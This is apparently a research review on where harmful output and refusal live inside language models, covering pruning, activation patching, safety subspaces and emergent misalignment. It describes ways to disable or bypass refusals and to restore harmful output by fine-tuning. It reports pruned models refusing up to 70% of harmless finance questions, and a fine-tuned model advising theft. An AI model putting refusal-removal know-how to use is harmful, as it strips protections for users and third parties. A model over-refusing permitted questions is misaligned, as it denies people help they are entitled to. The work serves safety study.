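Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, paired harmful prompts with harmless versions that differed by a few words. They replaced activations from the harmful run with those from the harmless one and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved toward the harmless case. Late layers had the largest effect, mostly through their MLP blocks. The same was true of base models, which have had no safety training to connect harmful requests to a refusal, so late MLP blocks may simply be where a model converts its representation of a prompt into words.

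The two studies also disagree about the last layer. In Ganguli and Moraffah's experiment, replacing it moved the probabilities away from the harmless case. A complete swap of the state after that layer should have reproduced the harmless answer, so they probably replaced something narrower than Guo's team did. Ganguli and Moraffah also propose that a small set of neurons acts as a gate for harmful output, but no small group of neurons had a significant effect, which fits a widely spread mechanism better.

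Zhu and colleagues found safety-specific changes earlier in the network. For each layer, they compared how much reasoning training had changed the activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In layers 15 to 19 of the 28-layer 7B model, activations changed 25 to 50% more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. In the last seven layers, they changed more on harmless prompts.

They then penalised any movement along a direction that separates refusing from complying. The penalty kept harmful answers at 11% when applied to layers 15 to 19 during the same reasoning training, but they rose to 19% when it was extended to layer 23. This is causal evidence that the middle layers matter for refusal. However, the penalty also made the 7B model use extended reasoning less often, so it may have protected refusals partly by discouraging the replies in which they fail.

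Reasoning and safety also appear to share neurons. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Hanqi Yan and colleagues in which disabling certain neurons made models both less safe and worse at reasoning. The neurons that connect harmful requests to a refusal may therefore also be used for reasoning, which would explain how training on mathematics can disrupt refusals.

### Do these studies measure the same thing?

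They agree in outline that something related to harm survives when behaviour changes, but they measure different things.

| Study | Training it examines | Evidence about harm | Evidence about refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Preference training against toxic text | Neurons that promote abusive words | None, since the model only writes milder text |
| Jain and colleagues | Safety fine-tuning | Clusters of safe and unsafe inputs | A "null" token |
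| Zhao and colleagues | Malicious fine-tuning of chat models | Activations at the end of the instruction | Activations at the end of the prompt |
| Guo and colleagues | Ordinary fine-tuning of safe models | None directly | Scores of refusal words, and curvature |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reasoning fine-tuning of chat models | A probe for harmful prompts | A probe for the model's decision |

The last three studies examine how a model that already refuses stops refusing, while the routing account is about how a model comes to refuse. One process may not be the reverse of the other. Safety training could alter both the harm signal and its link to refusal, and later fine-tuning could then break only the link, which would produce the same results in those three rows. The studies that follow safety training itself find changes spread across the network, or a clearer separation between safe and unsafe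 inputs. Chopra's finding that safety training disturbed more features in an early layer than in a late one also suggests that the training does more than routing, though it rests on very few directions in one small model.

Researchers could test this directly with the patch from the refusal example. They would copy a base model's activations at the end of a harmful instruction into the safety-trained version and measure how far the refusal score falls.

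Gurnee and colleagues' Tylenol example suggests that it would fall, since only the post-trained model registered the danger while reading about the overdose. A patch from the base model would then carry a weaker harm signal, even if the concept of danger came entirely from pretraining. Safety training would have changed when the model applies that concept, as well as what it does next.

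## Does alignment training reorganise the weights that produce harmful content?

The routing account covers the decision to refuse, but little of the machinery that would produce the harmful answer if the refusal failed. If alignment training (the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and safe) changes only the routing, that machinery should be much the same afterwards.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei et al., 2026) tested this by pruning, which means permanently setting chosen weights to zero. The pruning removed individual numbers from the weight matrices, whereas most ablations remove whole heads, neurons or directions. The experiments mainly used three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

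### A score with a sign

The researchers first disabled refusals in a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. If $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the negative log-probability of harmful answer $x$, the score of weight $W_{ij}$ is its value times the gradient of the loss, averaged over the answers:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

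Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I$. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.5 has a score $I$ of −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answers less likely. If the gradient were +0.5, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make those answers more likely. Orgad and colleagues pruned only weights with strongly negative scores. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), whose method they adapted, uses the absolute value of the score, which treats both kinds of weight as equally important.

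Many weights that help to write a harmful answer also help to write any answer. The researchers therefore scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions, this time using absolute values in order to protect every weight with a large influence. The weights they pruned are those on the first list but not the second:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{harmful}}(q) - S^{\text{ordinary}}(p)$$

Here $q$ and $p$ set how many of the top-scoring weights go on each list. The final set contained about 0.0005 to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

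### What the pruned models lost

The main tests used a separate collection of harmful requests in five categories, including malware, hate speech and physical harm. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how useful it was, so an answer that didn't refuse but gave no useful help scored low. Because chat models refuse most such requests, the researchers also tested them using several methods to bypass or disable their refusals.

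Pruning lowered the average score under each method, but by very different amounts. After fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data, the Llama model scored 0.300 unpruned and 0.036 pruned, while the larger Qwen model scored 0.224 unpruned and 0.153 pruned. In the most demanding test, the pruned Llama model still scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 unpruned.

General abilities declined slightly. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model, and average accuracy on a set of standard language tests fell by 4 or 5 points. Pruning random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmful output less than pruning the top ones, and in Llama it damaged instruction-following more.

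To see whether different kinds of harmful content depend on the same weights, the researchers chose weights using one category of request and tested the model on another, after removing requests that belonged to both. Changing the weights chosen from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which is good evidence that these kinds of content depend on shared weights.

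The pruned models often produced repeated letters or broken phrases about safety instead of a harmful answer. Their answers to trivia questions were as coherent as before. Pruning therefore damaged the models' ability to write harmful answers, which is different from improving their values.

### Is harmful content unusually easy to remove?

Orgad and colleagues ran a control to check whether this method could cut out any ability. They used it to look for weights responsible for factual knowledge. Pruning these weights lowered trivia accuracy, but it also lowered harmful output roughly in proportion, so factual knowledge was not separable in the same way.

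The control rules out that every ability is separable, but factual knowledge is a very broad ability that harmful answers also need. A narrow, harmless skill such as writing recipes would be a closer comparison. If recipe writing could be removed as cleanly as malware writing, the compactness of the weights that produce harmful content would have little to do with harm. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities might be separable too.

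Pruning also had a side effect that did not show up on the general benchmarks. The researchers wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some requests that models learn to refuse. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on these questions from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller model began with an apology 73% of the time and the larger one 46%. Neither had done so before pruning. The pruned weights therefore support some legitimate answers as well as harmful ones.

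### Writing harmful content and understanding it

A model that can't write malware might still be able to explain why malware is dangerous. The table shows how pruning the weights that produce harmful output affected four abilities. For the first four rows, the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer so that a refusal would not hide what the model could do.

| Measure | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
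|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Recognises harmful requests | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Calls harmless requests harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refuses to explain the harm | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

After pruning, the models could mostly still recognise and explain harmful content, although Llama began to classify about a third of harmless requests as harmful. Without the supplied opening, both models refused almost every request to explain. Orgad and colleagues conclude that refusal blocks abilities the models still have. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples restored much of the harmful output, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. However, the recovered answers often looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

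Conversely, removing the weights behind refusal left harmful output intact, so a model can lose either ability without losing the other. The sets of weights for producing, refusing, explaining and recognising harm also barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair.

Removing refusal without also reducing understanding was harder. When Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from the 14B Qwen model using Wei and colleagues' method, the score for its explanations fell from 5.0 to 2.4. Asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, the model responded that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. That method removes about 2,600 times as many weights as Orgad and colleagues' own, so some of the decline may be general damage. Their own method lowered the score less, to 3.7.

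The two mechanisms also differ in how they are spread across layers. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers removed refusal as thoroughly as pruning them in every layer. These layers were between about a third and three-quarters of the way through each network, which fits Zhu and colleagues' evidence for middle layers better than Guo and colleagues' emphasis on the last layer. No comparably narrow band accounted for harmful output, and in the Qwen models even half the layers did not.

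### Separation before and after alignment training

To find out where the separation comes from, Orgad and colleagues repeated the pruning on base models and on successive training stages of OLMo 3. For each model, they tried many settings and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 10 points. They measured harmfulness with two tests. The first is designed to get past the model's refusals but leaves the weights behind refusal in place, so pruning can reduce measured harmfulness just by making the model refuse more. The second also removes those weights, and they ran it only on post-trained models.

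| Model | Reduction, refusal machinery in place | Reduction, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57.2% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 97.2% | not run |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 18.3% | not run |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after pretraining | 47.1% | not run |
| OLMo 3 7B, after midtraining | 54.7% | not run |
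| OLMo 3 7B, after long-text training | 77.6% | not run |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

The post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral were much more separable than their base versions, but Qwen's base model was already as separable as its chat model. Orgad and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of refusals, since the base model refused or added a warning in 48% of cases before any pruning.

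After supervised fine-tuning, pruning OLMo 3 seemed to work well at reducing harmful content, but most of the reduction disappeared once the researchers removed refusal, because pruning had mainly strengthened the refusals. From the DPO stage on, the reduction remained even after refusal was removed. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembles OLMo 3 before DPO.

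OLMo 3 was as able to write harmful answers after DPO as before it. With refusals removed and no pruning, it scored 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 after DPO. But after DPO, pruning a small set of weights could remove this ability with little damage to others.

These reductions are probably optimistic, because they are the best results from many settings and were measured on requests from the same collection as the pruning data. On the separate requests, pruning with the chosen setting cut the Llama model's score by only about half in the most demanding test.

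### Why the comparison is not a controlled experiment

Orgad and colleagues did not train these models, so they could not vary one thing at a time. Llama, Qwen and Mistral differ in their data and in every stage of their training. The OLMo 3 stages share a training history, but DPO always comes after supervised fine-tuning and uses preference pairs on many subjects. The separation might come from DPO as a method, from the safety examples in its data, or just from more training. The researchers say they would need a more controlled setting to tell which.

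Such an experiment would start from one supervised checkpoint and train two copies with DPO on the same number of preference pairs, with safety pairs included for only one copy. If the weights that produce harmful content became separable only in that copy, alignment would be the likely cause. If they became separable in both, the cause would be something more general about preference training.

Model size also affects whether harmful output can be separated from general ability. Among Qwen chat models, the two were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable at 7 billion with a significant loss of ability, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Alignment training alone therefore doesn't guarantee that they can be separated.

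### Emergent misalignment uses different weights

Orgad and colleagues initially proposed that emergent misalignment occurs because one small set of weights supports every kind of harmful output, so training that strengthens those weights for one kind should strengthen the others. They tested this with three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports.

They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice and had it answer 1,000 further questions. They used those answers to identify the weights responsible, pruned the same weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the bad advice. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, misaligned and outside the subject of the training data.

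Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and all three subjects, while pruning random weights did not reduce it. Pruning weights chosen using one subject often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. After training on bad medical advice, an unpruned Qwen model told a user who was tired of her husband to steal from him, while the pruned one suggested couples' therapy. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice in the subject they were trained on about as well as unpruned ones, even on the questions used to choose the weights.

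That last result goes beyond Nadaf's experiment, in which blocking a persona subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault. Here, pruning reduced the fault's spread, but the model still learned the narrow fault itself. The separation was not always clean, since one of these prunings noticeably harmed the 14B Qwen model's coding.

However, pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. This suggests that complying with a harmful request and giving bad advice in reply to an innocent question depend largely on different weights, so the compactness of the weights for the first behaviour cannot explain the second. The later version of the study treats the two behaviours as distinct.

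*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a related result for reward models, which score answers during training. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful preference pairs raised a Llama-based model's preference for harmful answers from 0% to at least 87.6%. It also compressed the model's activations into a narrower range, but control data compressed them just as much without reversing the model's preferences. This is another case where compactness alone did not produce the harmful behaviour, though it is only indirect evidence because the compression was in activations rather than weights.

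### The search for a safety subspace

Orgad and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, who looked for a part of weight space specific to safety and did not find one. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which alignment had changed each matrix most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model again and kept only the part of the new change, $\Delta_T$, that lay along the top $k$ of those directions:

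$$W = W_{\text{aligned}} + P_k\,\Delta_T$$

where $P_k$ is the projection onto the $k$ directions. If these directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered for harmful fine-tuning and not for training on mathematics. Instead, they made both kinds of training more effective than random directions did. When the training data mixed mathematics with harmful examples, removing the same directions reduced the harm and the mathematical gains together.

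The researchers also compared the main directions of change from different kinds of fine-tuning. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful changes were the closest match, rather than the harmful change and the reversal of alignment. The results held across five Llama and Qwen models, and also held when the safety training used only DPO.

This is convincing evidence that the largest changes made by alignment are not specific to safety, but weaker evidence that no safety-specific direction exists. Suppose 98% of the change to a matrix teaches the model to follow instructions and 2% teaches it to refuse. The leading directions would mostly reflect instruction-following, even if refusal had a small direction of its own. Ponkshe and colleagues partly address this problem by repeating the analysis on base models trained only on safe answers, but such examples also teach a base model how to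 answer questions in general.

They found similar overlap in activations. The main directions in which activations varied on harmful prompts were often as close to those for mathematics problems as to those for other harmful prompts. This is compatible with the evidence for refusal and harmfulness directions, because two groups of activations can vary along the same hundred directions and still have different averages along one of them.

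### Unit, target and method

In earlier work on Llama-2 chat models, Wei and colleagues isolated a safety-critical region of about 3% of the weights and, separately, one of about 2.5% of the ranks, which are directions in a layer's output and so a kind of linear subspace. Removing either largely destroyed refusal and had a much smaller effect on general accuracy. Saying that safety is separable in single weights but not in linear subspaces is therefore not enough to reconcile the studies.

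| Study | Unit | How the researchers found it | Subtracted what ordinary tasks need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights; output directions | Importance for refusals | Yes |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Directions in weight space | Largest changes during alignment or safety training | No |
| Orgad and colleagues | Single weights | Signed contribution to harmful answers | Yes |

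The subtraction probably matters more than the unit. Without it, Wei and colleagues also found entanglement, since removing the most important direction for refusals lowered general accuracy from 58% to 38%. Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for what makes a model safe, while Orgad and colleagues looked for what it needs to write harmful content, and one could be compact even if the other were not. Model size may also contribute to the difference in results, because Ponkshe's models had at most 7 billion parameters and Orgad's clearest results came from larger ones.

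Li, Su and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem for any claim to have found *the* safety region. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, they conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable region. They applied existing methods, including Wei and colleagues' scores, to ten safety datasets. The overlap across all ten resulting regions at once (Jaccard index) was 0.28 to 0.72 in most settings, and it fell sharply after they subtracted components needed for ordinary tasks.

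Their standard is strict, because it counts a weight as shared only if it is selected for every dataset. For Llama-2-7B, one method that selected the top 1% of weights gave an overlap of 0.29, whereas ten random selections of that size would share almost no weights. The regions therefore do have a common core, but some of it consists of weights that matter for almost any text, since removing the weights used for ordinary tasks lowered the overlap to 0.18.

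In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect such variation. They trained a mask to find a set of MLP neurons, with under 1% of the parameters, that would produce refusals when the other MLP neurons were switched off. They found such circuits even in base models, which already refused 16 to 48% of harmful requests. Ablating the circuit almost eliminated those refusals. But when they ran the search several times on one checkpoint of Llama-3-8B, the circuits shared only 26% of their parts.

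The circuit also drifted during safety fine-tuning. When each search started from the previous circuit, the overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. A model can evidently use several partly different sets of neurons to refuse. Orgad and colleagues saw something similar in Llama, where two methods of removing refusal worked comparably well but selected almost entirely different weights.

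This redundancy may make refusals hard to preserve. Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights during later fine-tuning, but the model still lost its refusals after training on 100 harmless examples, possibly because it learned to answer by a path that avoided the frozen weights. Yu and colleagues had more success with the opposite approach, letting safety training change only the refusal circuit. Compared with ordinary safety training, this lowered the rate of harmful compliance by an average of 2.3 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning and 6.5 with DPO, and it preserved general abilities better.

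### Consequences for the routing account

The pruning results support the routing account's claim that knowledge of harm survives alignment training. After pruning, the models could still recognise and explain harm, and they could relearn much of what they had lost.

These results do not fit the stronger claim that training changes only the routing. If DPO had only adjusted $w$ in the refusal formula, removing refusal should have made OLMo 3 respond to pruning much as it did before DPO. Instead, the reduction in harmfulness for the same loss in performance rose from 38.5% to 94.1%. Alignment training can apparently change which weights a model's ability to do harm depends on without removing that ability or the model's knowledge.

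Training might have moved the production of harmful answers into new weights. Or the same weights might have produced them all along, and training removed the backups that used to compensate when those weights were pruned. To test this, researchers could find the critical weights after DPO and prune the same positions in the earlier OLMo 3 checkpoint, which has the same architecture. If that also stopped the earlier checkpoint from producing harmful answers with refusal disabled, the weights would already have had this role before DPO.

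It is also not settled whether these weights are value-laden. Their main known use is to produce harmful answers, so they are more likely to be value-laden than a copying head or a harm detector. But pruning them also stopped Llama from answering most harmless questions about money, so the model may use them to answer frankly on any subject it has learned to treat as risky. Asking a pruned model to write a convincing threat for a crime novel, or to describe an overdose for a nurse, would help distinguish these possibilities.
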